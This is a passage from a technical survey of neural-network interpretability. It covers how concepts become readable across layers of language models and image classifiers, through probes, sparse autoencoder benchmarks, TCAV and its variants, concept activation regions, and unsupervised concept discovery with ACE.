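| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.730 | 0.900 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 0.723 | 0.885 | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.901 | 0.862 |
| Other facts (Counterfact) | 0.496 | 0.696 | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.776 | 0.729 |
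| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 0.519 | 0.617 | 0.658 | 0.733 | 0.675 | 0.604 |
| Coinflip | 0.690 | 0.605 | 0.765 | 0.880 | 0.785 | 0.570 |

A probe can already tell true statements about cities from false ones a quarter of the way through the model's layers. Probes succeed on the two reasoning tasks only in deeper layers, and their accuracy peaks about two thirds of the way through and then falls. Jin and colleagues use the term "concept depth" for this pattern, in which models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers.

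Ease and early layers are less closely linked than that summary suggests. Jin and colleagues put the same questions to three other language models to rank the tasks by difficulty. Sarcasm was harder (0.660 correct) than the multi-step questions (0.697), yet the probes on Gemma-7B detected it in much earlier layers. Jin and colleagues class sarcasm as easy because of the probes' results, which makes the link partly circular.

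They also class CommonClaim, a set of statements that people labelled as common knowledge or not, as a task that models already understand in shallow layers. But the concept becomes more readable with depth, as the probe's F1 score on Gemma-7B rises from 0.053 at the first layer to 0.498 by half depth. The accuracy figures don't show this improvement, because accuracy is already 0.737 at the first layer. A probe can combine such high accuracy with such a low F1 score only by giving the same answer almost every time, which works when one answer is much more common.

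The late decline on reasoning tasks contrasts with the steady improvement in ResNet-50, which learned the same classes that its probes predicted. A language model learns to predict the next token, and that training does not require the answer to a coin puzzle to stay easy to read in the last layer. Coinflip is also the smallest of the nine datasets, with 500 questions, so its curve is probably the noisiest.

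### From a probe to a single feature

These curves do not show that the layers contain legible features. A probe can weight every coordinate of a layer, so it may find a direction that is the sum of many unrelated features. For example, a layer might have no feature for "true statement" but hundreds for particular pairs of city and country. A probe could add these up and identify true statements with high accuracy, while someone who inspected the features one by one would find only the city and country pairs. Conversely, a layer full of easily described features may lack the concept that a researcher chose to test.

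Sparse probing comes closer to testing single features. It trains a probe on only the k sparse autoencoder features that best separate positive from negative examples. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) note in *CE-Bench* that k = 1 favours human interpretability, while a larger k allows for concepts spread over several features.

### SAE features from early to late layers

Early evidence on SAE features suggested that legibility declines towards the output. In the 2023 tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the advantage of SAE features over other directions had almost disappeared by the final layer. The scoring ignored a feature's effect on the output, so it could miss part of what a feature does. In one of their case studies, removing a feature that was active on apostrophes mainly lowered the predicted score of a following "s", as in "let's". Language models of the time also struggled to spot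 patterns that depend on the previous or next token.

Different features are also strongest at different depths. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) give two examples from Pythia-160M in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*. A feature for words about visual media was most active in early layers and faded later, while one for expressions of time grew stronger with depth. They argue that an SAE trained on one layer misses features that peak elsewhere. Their RouteSAE instead chooses a layer for each input and passes its activations to a shared SAE. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it found 22.5 per cent more interpretable features than an ordinary SAE on layer 11, about three quarters of the way through, and its interpretation score was 22.3 per cent higher. However, choosing the layer at random sometimes yielded even more features, so some of the extra features probably come from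 using several layers rather than choosing well among them.

#### A benchmark that favours the middle

Gulko and colleagues designed CE-Bench to compare SAEs without using a language model to judge descriptions. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects, and the two stories in each pair describe the same subject in opposite ways. For the subject "computer", one story describes a machine that solves the mysteries of the genome, and the other describes a device that cannot add two numbers.

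Let V₁ and V₂ be the average strengths of all the SAE's features over the first and second story. The benchmark calculates

contrast = max |V₁ − V₂|

independence = max |(V₁ + V₂) − average of (V₁ + V₂) over all pairs|

score = contrast + independence − 0.25 · sparsity

after rescaling the features to a comparable range. The contrast is high if at least one feature distinguishes the two stories, and the independence is high if at least one responds unusually strongly to their shared subject. The sparsity term is there because sparsity correlated negatively with interpretability in early experiments.

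Gulko and colleagues tested SAEs on layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0. Layers 10 and 15 scored highest, and the team suggests that the middle layers are the best place to look for interpretable features.

The design of the score may account for some of this. Because the score takes a maximum, a single feature decides each part of it for a pair of stories, so the result describes the most responsive feature rather than a typical one. The stories also differ more in meaning than in spelling or punctuation, so a layer with thousands of clear features for prefixes and capital letters could score badly.

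CE-Bench ranked 77 per cent of pairs of SAEs in the same order as SAEBench, an established benchmark that does use a language model. But nearly all the SAEs in that comparison came from layer 12, and the SAEs used to compare layers had no SAEBench scores available. The agreement therefore supports CE-Bench's ranking of SAE designs much more than its ranking of layers.

#### Explaining what goes in and what comes out

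Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, separated what activates a feature from what the feature does. Earlier scores had mixed or ignored the two. Their example is a feature that responds to "cat" and "kitten" and, when strengthened, makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The labels "cat feature" and "cuteness feature" would each describe only one of these aspects.

Their system, DAFI, is an AI agent that writes three descriptions of each feature, runs experiments on the model and revises the descriptions for up to ten rounds. It tests the description of the inputs with two measures. Activation coverage is the share of prompts fitting the description that activate the feature, and boundary rejection is the share of near misses that don't. If the agent describes the cat feature as responding to all pets, coverage will fall because prompts about hamsters won't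 activate it. If the description mentions only kittens, boundary rejection will fall because prompts about adult cats will count as near misses but still activate the feature.

The output score tests the description of the feature's effects. Suppose strengthening the cat feature raises the logit of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "purr" by 1, and lowers the logit of "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", which account for 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 5/6 = 0.83. The broader description "adjectives" also covers "fierce", which the feature suppresses, so it scores (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

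The third description explains how the inputs and effects are connected, for example by saying that mentions of cats steer the text towards affection. A language model gives this description a functional score from 1 to 5, based on how well the evidence supports the connection.

Liu and colleagues applied DAFI to 50 SAE features from each of five layers of Gemma-2-2B. These are the average scores after revision, except in the column for first attempts:

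| Layer | Activation coverage | Boundary rejection | Output score, first attempt | Output score | Functional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.230 | 0.682 | 3.94 |
| 6 | 0.952 | 0.920 | 0.313 | 0.714 | 3.86 |
| 12 | 0.948 | 0.900 | 0.276 | 0.664 | 3.92 |
| 18 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.338 | 0.719 | 3.94 |
| 24 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.468 | 0.697 | 4.28 |

Layer 0 did best on both tests of what activates a feature. Many of its features respond to pieces of words, capital letters or punctuation, which are easy to describe exactly. Layer 24 had the highest functional score, with layers 0 and 18 tied well behind it. Layer 24 is the second-to-last layer, so little processing remains between its features and the output.

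On the first attempt, effects were also much easier to describe at layer 24 than at layer 0. After revision the two layers were nearly equal, so layer 0's initial deficit was partly due to how much effort went into the descriptions. With only 50 features per layer, the remaining gaps are too small to rank the layers.

Layer 12 had the lowest boundary rejection and the lowest final output score, although it lies between the two layers that scored highest on CE-Bench in the same model. The results are compatible because CE-Bench checks for a feature that separates opposite meanings, whereas DAFI tests how precisely one can describe features sampled from the layer. A middle layer can contain many abstract concepts that are hard to describe precisely in a sentence. Liu and colleagues observed that explanations of layer 12 features could be coherent even when the effects on particular tokens were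 indirect.

Of the 215 features with reliable descriptions of both inputs and effects, 70.7 per cent had effects that differed in meaning from their inputs. Usually the two were related, as with a layer 12 feature that responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. In a few cases the researchers found no connection, as with a layer 0 feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The exact share is uncertain, since two human raters who sorted a sample of 40 features into the same categories agreed on only 70 per cent of them. The functional score is more dependable, as it correlated at about 0.8 with each rater's judgement of how plausible the explanations were.

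### Features of a model that has learned nothing

A description can predict a feature's activations accurately even if the feature reveals nothing about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. In a third, they used the model as it was before training.

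A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged from a feature's description whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. These scores were high, but they fell close to chance when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random numbers each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained version.

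This is probably because the text itself provides the structure. Each token has its own embedding and most tokens are absent from most passages, so the input already resembles a sparse set of features. Random layers scramble the embeddings but can preserve enough of this structure for an SAE to recover features such as "active on the word 'whale'". Such a feature is easy to describe, but it reflects the vocabulary rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues illustrated this by passing three sparse features, compressed into two dimensions, through a small random network. They left open whether random networks only preserve sparse structure or also create it.

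A second measure did separate trained models from random ones. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

measures how widely the feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature that is active only on "whale" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random versions it was generally lower and showed no comparable rise. Training therefore makes later features less tied to single tokens, although high entropy alone does not prove that a feature is abstract. A polysemantic feature that mixes eight unrelated words would also score 3.

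This weakens any ranking of layers that relies on automated scores for what activates a feature. The excellent input scores at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B came largely from simple features of a kind that a random network may also have, and Liu and colleagues did not report a random control. The problem affects tests of a feature's effects less, because a random model's predictions are meaningless and strengthening one of its features should not promote a sensible group of words. The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite work on board games in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They point out that useful game concepts, unlike words, need not be rare in the input.

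### Shallower and deeper language models

None of the comparisons so far isolates total depth, because larger models in a family usually have more layers but are also wider. Jin and colleagues found that larger models generally reached higher peak probe accuracy and did so at earlier relative positions. Their results also show that extra size can help a probe without extra layers. Two of the models they tested, Qwen-0.5B and Qwen-1.8B, both have 24 layers, but at half depth, probes judging statements about cities had an accuracy of 0.935 on the smaller model and 0.975 on the larger.

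In experiments by Heap and colleagues, automated scores for SAE features also rose with model size, but they rose in randomised versions of the models as well. The researchers suspect this is because wider models have larger SAEs, whose features are more specific and easier to recognise. So a higher score for a deeper model is not evidence that its additional layers have learned clearer concepts.

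A more basic question is whether extra layers contain new concepts at all. Csordás and colleagues, who found that layers of a small and a large Qwen model match best at equal relative depths, also measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and what each layer adds to it in Llama 3.1 70B as the model worked on school mathematics problems. A positive value means that the layer strengthens what is already there, a negative value means that it erases something, and a value near zero means that it writes something new.

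Layers in much of the first half of the network tended to erase existing content. Around the middle, they abruptly began to strengthen it instead, and their contributions became smaller relative to the total. At about the same point, the logit lens began to match the model's final choice of likely tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half still damaged the prediction of the current token, but it had little effect on what other layers computed and almost none on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines a prediction rather than building further concepts from earlier ones.

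They also looked for signs that harder problems use more layers. The later layers contributed the same amount regardless of how difficult a mathematics problem was or how many facts the model had to combine to answer a question. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that useful computation was similarly concentrated in language models trained on proteins. Across 26 models from seven families, a subset of layers often did most of the computation that mattered for later tasks, and the others mainly made small refinements.

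If extra layers mostly refine predictions, a deeper model would offer more places to look at similar concepts, which would not necessarily be clearer or more obscure. The evidence for this is limited, however, because most of the measurements on Llama came from ten problems and the tests of difficulty used 20 per level. Cosine similarity can also miss new features that a layer writes while strengthening old ones. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted performance among 132 base models on a public leaderboard even after they controlled for other aspects of scale, so the additional layers do something useful. When they trained small models from scratch on mathematics alone, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. The lack of composition may therefore come from training on general text rather than from the transformer itself.

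### Layers in a loop

Some language models pass their activations through the same layers several times. Researchers can make such a looped model deeper without adding weights or width, which avoids the main problem with comparing models of different sizes. Looping might also make concepts easier to follow if the model solved a problem in steps and each pass left a readable intermediate result.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate reasoning steps in Huginn-3.5B, a looped model, as it did arithmetic. If a model works out (3 + 4) × 2 in two steps, a lens should show 7 rising among the likely tokens before 14 does. The paper tracked the ranks of intermediate and final results and found only limited evidence that they rose in this order. Readability varied sharply with the layer's position in the loop and with the decoding method. A layer could be easy to read with the logit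 lens but hard to read with a lens that decodes through the model's final layers, or the reverse. Extra passes through the loop improved accuracy only marginally, far less than letting a model write out its reasoning.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports a more favourable result with the newer tool. It treats each pass through the loop as a separate set of layers, so the lens can analyse a looped model like an ordinary deep one. The paper compares two looped models, Huginn and Ouro, with Qwen3.6-27B, whose 64 layers each have their own weights. It finds that the looped models also have a workspace of contents they can put into words and use flexibly. But linear maps failed to carry those contents across the boundaries between Ouro's loops, or across more than about two passes in Huginn. In these models, concepts can persist as depth increases even when a linear tool cannot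 read them from more than a few passes away.

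## Labelled concepts as directions in an image classifier

To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a person can collect pictures of striped things, find a direction in one layer that separates them from other pictures, and check whether moving the activations in that direction raises the score for "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced this method, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It can test any concept that people can illustrate, even one absent from the classifier's training labels. However, the result can change with the layer and the pictures used, and for concepts with little influence it can also vary between runs.

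### From pictures to a score

The first step is to record one layer's activations for two sets of pictures, one showing a concept, such as stripes, and one chosen at random. A linear classifier, a kind of probe, then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the activations for the striped pictures.

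Suppose a layer has two units, with average activations of (4, 5) for striped pictures and (1, 1) for random pictures. If the boundary that best separates the two sets is perpendicular to the line between these averages, the CAV points along (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1.

The second step uses photographs of zebras. For each photograph x, the sensitivity to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

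where f(x) is the layer's activations, h is the rest of the network up to the zebra score, and v is the CAV. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra score changes with each unit's activation. Multiplying it by the CAV, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products gives the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move in the striped direction. Here are five invented photographs:

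| Zebra photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| 5 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 |

The TCAV score is the share of photographs with a positive sensitivity, here 4/5 = 0.8. The size of the sensitivities does not affect the score, so photograph 5 counts as much as photograph 1. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that stripes provide 80 per cent of the evidence for a zebra.

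TCAV tests how the prediction responds to a small change along the concept's direction, which a probe alone does not do. This test partly meets Freiesleben's condition that manipulating a concept should change the prediction.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV scores in a case where they knew roughly the right answer. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed this reliance. Fifty people who instead looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a prediction, identified the more important concept only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

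### Chance

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random, and that CAV will have a TCAV score too. To guard against meaningless scores, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new set of random pictures each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value that they expect from a meaningless direction:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of runs)

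Ten runs that average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 give t = 9.5, while ten that average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.2 give t = 0.8, below the value of about 2.3 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

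*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant that compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained only on random pictures, because random CAVs often average close to 0.5 but not exactly 0.5. Neither version tests how the choice of striped pictures affects the result, because every run uses the same ones. With 500 runs, a tiny but steady difference from 0.5 can also be statistically significant.

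Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild assumptions that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The TCAV score may not stabilise in the same way. If the true sensitivity of a photograph is zero, errors in the CAV, however small, make the estimate positive in some runs and negative in others. Each change of sign switches the photograph's contribution to the score between 0 and 1.

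In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the count of positive signs with an average of Φ(α · S(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α sets its steepness. With α = 1, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 contribute 0.504 and 0.496 instead of 1 and 0, while a sensitivity of 2 still contributes 0.98. They also question the practice of dividing the random pictures among many CAVs and averaging the scores, because each CAV then learns from fewer pictures and is noisier. In their mathematical model, a single CAV trained on all the pictures, with a suitable α, gives the same average score, and its variance is no higher.

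### Different layers, different answers

Even a score that is stable from run to run can depend on the layer. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) calculated TCAV scores for zebras in many layers of three image classifiers. The spread in the table is the standard deviation across layers.

| Network | Striped: average | Striped: spread | Dotted: average | Dotted: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.783 | 0.185 | 0.463 | 0.218 |
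| ResNet50V2 | 0.593 | 0.073 | 0.470 | 0.063 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.601 | 0.145 | 0.484 | 0.130 |

On average, stripes scored higher than dots in every network, but someone who tested only one layer could have concluded otherwise. In one layer of GoogLeNet, every concept tested, including dots, scored high for zebras. ResNet50V2 has more than twice as many layers as GoogLeNet. Its scores were steadier, but those for stripes were much closer to 0.5. These scores are not evidence that extra depth makes "striped" clearer, and the two networks also differ in design, so depth may not explain the difference between their scores.

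Nicolson and colleagues explain why CAVs from different layers are not interchangeable. Let f be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer, a the activations of the earlier layer, and v₁ and v₂ the CAVs for "striped" in the two layers. Moving along either CAV would have the same effect on the network if, for every input,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

A single ReLU breaks this rule, because the v₂ it requires depends on the input. Let v₁ be a step of 1. If the earlier activation is 2, the step raises the ReLU's output from 2 to 3, so v₂ must be 1. If the activation is −3, the output is 0 before and after the step, so v₂ must be 0. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a smooth f can satisfy the rule only if it is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with every step of v₁. They think a trained network is unlikely to have this form.

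Two CAVs could break this rule slightly and still both represent stripes, so Nicolson and colleagues measured the gap between the two sides of the equation in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Some gap remained even when they adjusted v₂ to make it as small as possible. The gap was larger for ordinary "striped" CAVs, and larger still for random vectors. CAVs from different layers are therefore related but not equivalent. Synthetic pictures that strongly activate the CAVs for "car" suggest what changes between layers, as they show box-like shapes in earlier layers and whole sections of cars in later ones.

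The choice of layer can change the conclusion about whether a class is sensitive to a concept. In one image classifier, linear classifiers separated striped pictures from random ones with over 96 per cent accuracy in every layer tested. But tests at a layer near the output showed that stripes raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", while tests at earlier layers suggested that these classes were not sensitive to stripes.

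To see how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues calculated

consistency = |2 · (share of layers scoring above random CAVs − 0.5)|

Consistency is 1 if all the layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they split evenly. If six of eight layers score above random CAVs and two below, it is 0.5. The average was 0.868 across 16 concepts and 6 classes in eight late layers of the ResNet-50. About 14 per cent of concept-class pairs scored 0.5 or less, and 2 per cent scored 0. Most results therefore do not depend on the choice of layer, but identifying those that do requires testing more than one layer.

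They recommend testing several layers, but leave out any layer that has no nonlinearity after it, because the gradient there is the same for every photograph and each CAV can score only 0 or 1. Testing several layers does not always settle the question. In a classifier they trained to detect melanoma, a ruler in the picture seemed to raise the score for cancer in one layer and lower it in another, although the linear classifiers for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

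He and colleagues instead merge the CAVs from all layers into one vector, then translate it back into each layer. For dots in GoogLeNet, this reduced the spread of the scores from 0.218 to 0.019. But their training procedure penalises differences between layers, so a smaller spread is partly guaranteed. If stripes affect the prediction more in one layer than in another, the merged vector may hide that difference.

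### What else a direction picks up

A CAV can also represent more than its label. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with Elements, a collection of artificial images that each contain four coloured and textured shapes. They trained one network on images in which colour and shape were unrelated, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. In the second network, the CAV for "red" also partly represented triangles. It pointed in a somewhat similar direction to the CAV for "triangle", and "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the network probably did not rely on red to recognise them. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever the colour.

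CAVs for concepts that exclude each other pointed away from each other. For example, the CAV for "red" pointed away from those for "blue" and "green", so it also meant "not blue" and "not green".

A CAV can also encode position in the image. In a convolutional layer, it gives each channel a separate weight at each place in the picture. If all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the CAV will have most of its weight there and represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues used this deliberately to study a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while the scores for stripes on the right often did not differ from those of random CAVs.

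Nicolson and colleagues recommend mapping how much weight a CAV gives to each part of the picture, and checking that the CAVs for related concepts have the expected similarities. The melanoma classifier failed the second check. With random pictures as the comparison set, the linear classifiers for medical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. Using pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature raised this to 60 to 75 per cent. However, the CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then often became more similar to each other than to those for other concepts, probably because they shared comparison pictures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could support meaningful scores.

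### The pictures that define a concept

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied the choice of pictures more systematically in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They explained a single ResNet-18, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, using two probe datasets (collections of pictures with labelled concepts), ADE20k and Pascal. Both are parts of Broden, the collection used in Network Dissection.

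For each of 32 concepts common enough to test, one CAV was trained on each of two datasets. The linear classifiers ranked a picture with the concept above one without it about 90 per cent of the time. But the cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept averaged less than 0.1. It was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock".

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many directions can separate the same pictures, so two dissimilar CAVs may both detect rocks well. This matters less for a probe, which only has to detect the concept. A TCAV score depends on the direction itself, so the two CAVs can give different scores.

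Other methods were also sensitive to the dataset. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different labels with ADE20k than with Pascal. One unit matched "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect this is because the datasets differ in content; dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. The researchers advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. But few labelled datasets exist, which is one reason for interest in methods that find concepts without labels.

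#### Concepts that are harder than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" seems to assume that the network recognises these objects first and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the objects are easier to learn than the scenes. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the activations of a ResNet-18 and compared their performance with the scene classifier's. They measured performance by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the right pictures first, and adjusted it to treat all concepts and classes as equally common.

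The median was 7.6 per cent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. In CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the median was 2.3 per cent for visual attributes such as wing colour and 65.9 per cent for species. The bathroom class scored 43.3 per cent, higher than all five concepts in its explanation, which ranged from 39.9 per cent for "toilet" to 9.6 per cent for "screen door".

The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because the whole network was trained to recognise them, whereas each concept had only a linear classifier on features learned for another task. Screen doors may also be hard to detect because they fill a small part of the picture. Even so, a network that recognises bathrooms better than screen doors probably does not depend on finding a screen door to recognise a bathroom.

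#### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked 125 people to use explanations made of labelled concepts to guess which of four scenes the network had predicted for a photograph. Participants first marked which listed concepts appeared in the photograph, then saw how their answers added up to a score for each scene.

| Concepts on the list | Present concepts that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct guesses |
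|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

People who saw example photographs of each scene instead of concepts guessed correctly 60.0 per cent of the time and needed only 11.6 seconds. The labelled concepts therefore gave little or no advantage over the photographs.

In a separate question, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the network's predictions more often. Only 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore set an upper limit of 32 concepts, far below the 1,197 in Broden. This limit reflects which of the five options people preferred, and nobody had to work with 64 concepts. Recognition rates had already fallen sharply between 8 and 16 concepts. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and specialists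 looking for faults in a network might accept longer lists.

### Curved boundaries

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate pictures with a concept from pictures without it. Crabbé points out that a good classifier need not meet this condition. Suppose its last hidden layer has two units and puts tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate each animal from the other three, so the network can classify them all. But the striped animals are at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them from the lions and cows.

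A concept activation region can include both corners. Its starting point is the concept's density at a point h in the activation space:

density(h) = average closeness to examples with the concept − average closeness to examples without it

One measure of closeness is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two points. A new picture at (0.9, 0.8) has a closeness of 0.951 to the tigers and 0.001 to the zebras, an average of 0.476. For the lions and cows the average is 0.032. The density is the difference between these averages, 0.44, and because it is positive, the picture is in the striped region. In practice, Crabbé uses a support vector classifier, which learns a similar curved boundary but needs to keep only some of the examples.

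Crabbé compared curved and flat boundaries on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The curved boundaries were clearly more accurate on new examples, especially in later layers. Early layers often have far more dimensions than examples, which makes a flat separation easier to find. Later layers have fewer dimensions, so flat boundaries often lost accuracy there, while curved ones tended to gain it. When a linear probe loses accuracy, the layer may therefore still encode the concept, but in a way that is harder to separate with a flat boundary.

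Some of the bird concepts could not be detected reliably in the earlier layers of an Inception network. Crabbé takes this to suggest that difficult concepts require deeper networks, but the comparison was between layers of one network, so it supports only a claim about layer position.

A curved boundary has no single direction, so it needs a different score. The TCAR score is the share of a class's pictures that fall inside the concept's region. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs fall inside the striped region, the score is 0.9. TCAR scores correlated more strongly than TCAV scores with the true share of pictures containing each concept, at 1.00 against 0.60 for digits and 0.86 against 0.52 for birds.

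This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAV is not designed to measure how common a concept is. If every zebra in a collection had stripes but the classifier relied on the shape of the head, the correct TCAR score for stripes would be high even though the correct TCAV score would not. Concept activation regions are better at detecting a concept in a layer, but the TCAR score is not evidence that the network uses the concept.

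### Labelled concepts and clusters on MNIST

Concept activation regions can also be used to compare labelled concepts with groups that an algorithm finds in the same activations. *In Search of Meaning* (2025) reports a pilot study in which Bíla and Farkaš made this comparison in a three-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each layer, they trained a classifier with a curved boundary to detect each of four labelled concepts. They then grouped the activations by agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups, and trained the same kind of classifier to recognise each cluster. On average, the classifiers were more accurate for clusters than for labelled concepts, and accuracy for both rose towards the output.

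The clusters' higher accuracy is partly a result of the method. The clustering algorithm groups nearby points, and the classifier assigns membership by how near a point is to known examples. Even if the points were spread evenly over a square, clustering would divide it into compact patches that a classifier could learn easily. Labelled concepts come from people who have never seen the activation space, so the examples of a concept may be scattered across it. Bíla and Farkaš attribute the higher accuracy to this difference.

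High accuracy for a cluster also does not show that a person would recognise what its members have in common. Testing that would require showing people some members of a cluster and asking them to pick out new ones. Repeating the comparison on a network with random weights would show how much of the clusters' advantage exists before training.

The task probably explains the rise towards the output. The network learns to separate ten digits, and simple visual concepts depend heavily on the digit. For example, almost every 0 and 8 contains a loop, while a 1 does not. As the network separates the digits, the concepts tied to them also become easier to separate, much as the class labels became easier to read in later blocks of ResNet-50. The pilot used only four concepts, simple greyscale images and three layers, so it cannot show whether the same would happen with concepts shared by several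 classes, such as stripes on tigers and zebras. It also provides no evidence about total depth, because the reported comparison covers networks of a single depth.

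## Visual concepts found without labels

Tests that use labelled concepts can reveal only the concepts someone thought to label. A person studying how a classifier recognises basketball might collect pictures of balls and hoops and never think of jerseys. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which finds candidate concepts in a class's own photographs. For one classifier, ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept for "basketball", ahead of the ball. The researchers then checked 50 training photographs of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

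People usually find visual concepts discovered without labels coherent, and later methods have made these concepts more faithful to the network's predictions. Late layers tend to merge the different things that appear in photographs of one class, so some methods use earlier layers to find finer concepts. All these methods still depend on human choices, and there is little evidence that repeated runs find the same concepts.

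### From photographs to clusters

ACE explains one class at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, as follows:

1. Take 50 photographs of the class and cut each into about 15, then 50, then 80 segments. Coarse cuts tend to capture objects, and fine cuts capture parts and textures.
2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size, fill the space around it with grey, and record the activations at a late layer.
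3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, and keep only the 40 segments nearest the centre of each.
4. Drop clusters that are very small or come from only a few photographs.
5. Rank the remaining clusters by their TCAV scores.

The cuts produce about 7,250 segments per class, and at most 1,000 remain after the third step. Many of the discarded segments are meaningless fragments, but ACE also discards anything too rare or too varied to form a tight cluster.

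Thirty people took part in two experiments. In the first, they saw six images at a time and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. In the second, they chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and they chose the concept 95.6 per cent of the time. They also described their choice in one word. On average, 56 per cent gave the most common word or a synonym, and 77 per cent gave one of the two most common.

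Scores this close to 100 per cent show that the clusters look uniform, but they are too high to show whether discovered or labelled concepts are more coherent. Participants may also have identified some answers by colour alone. The naming task was harder. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These descriptions imply different activations for a photograph of someone's back, so people can agree that segments belong together without agreeing on the concept.

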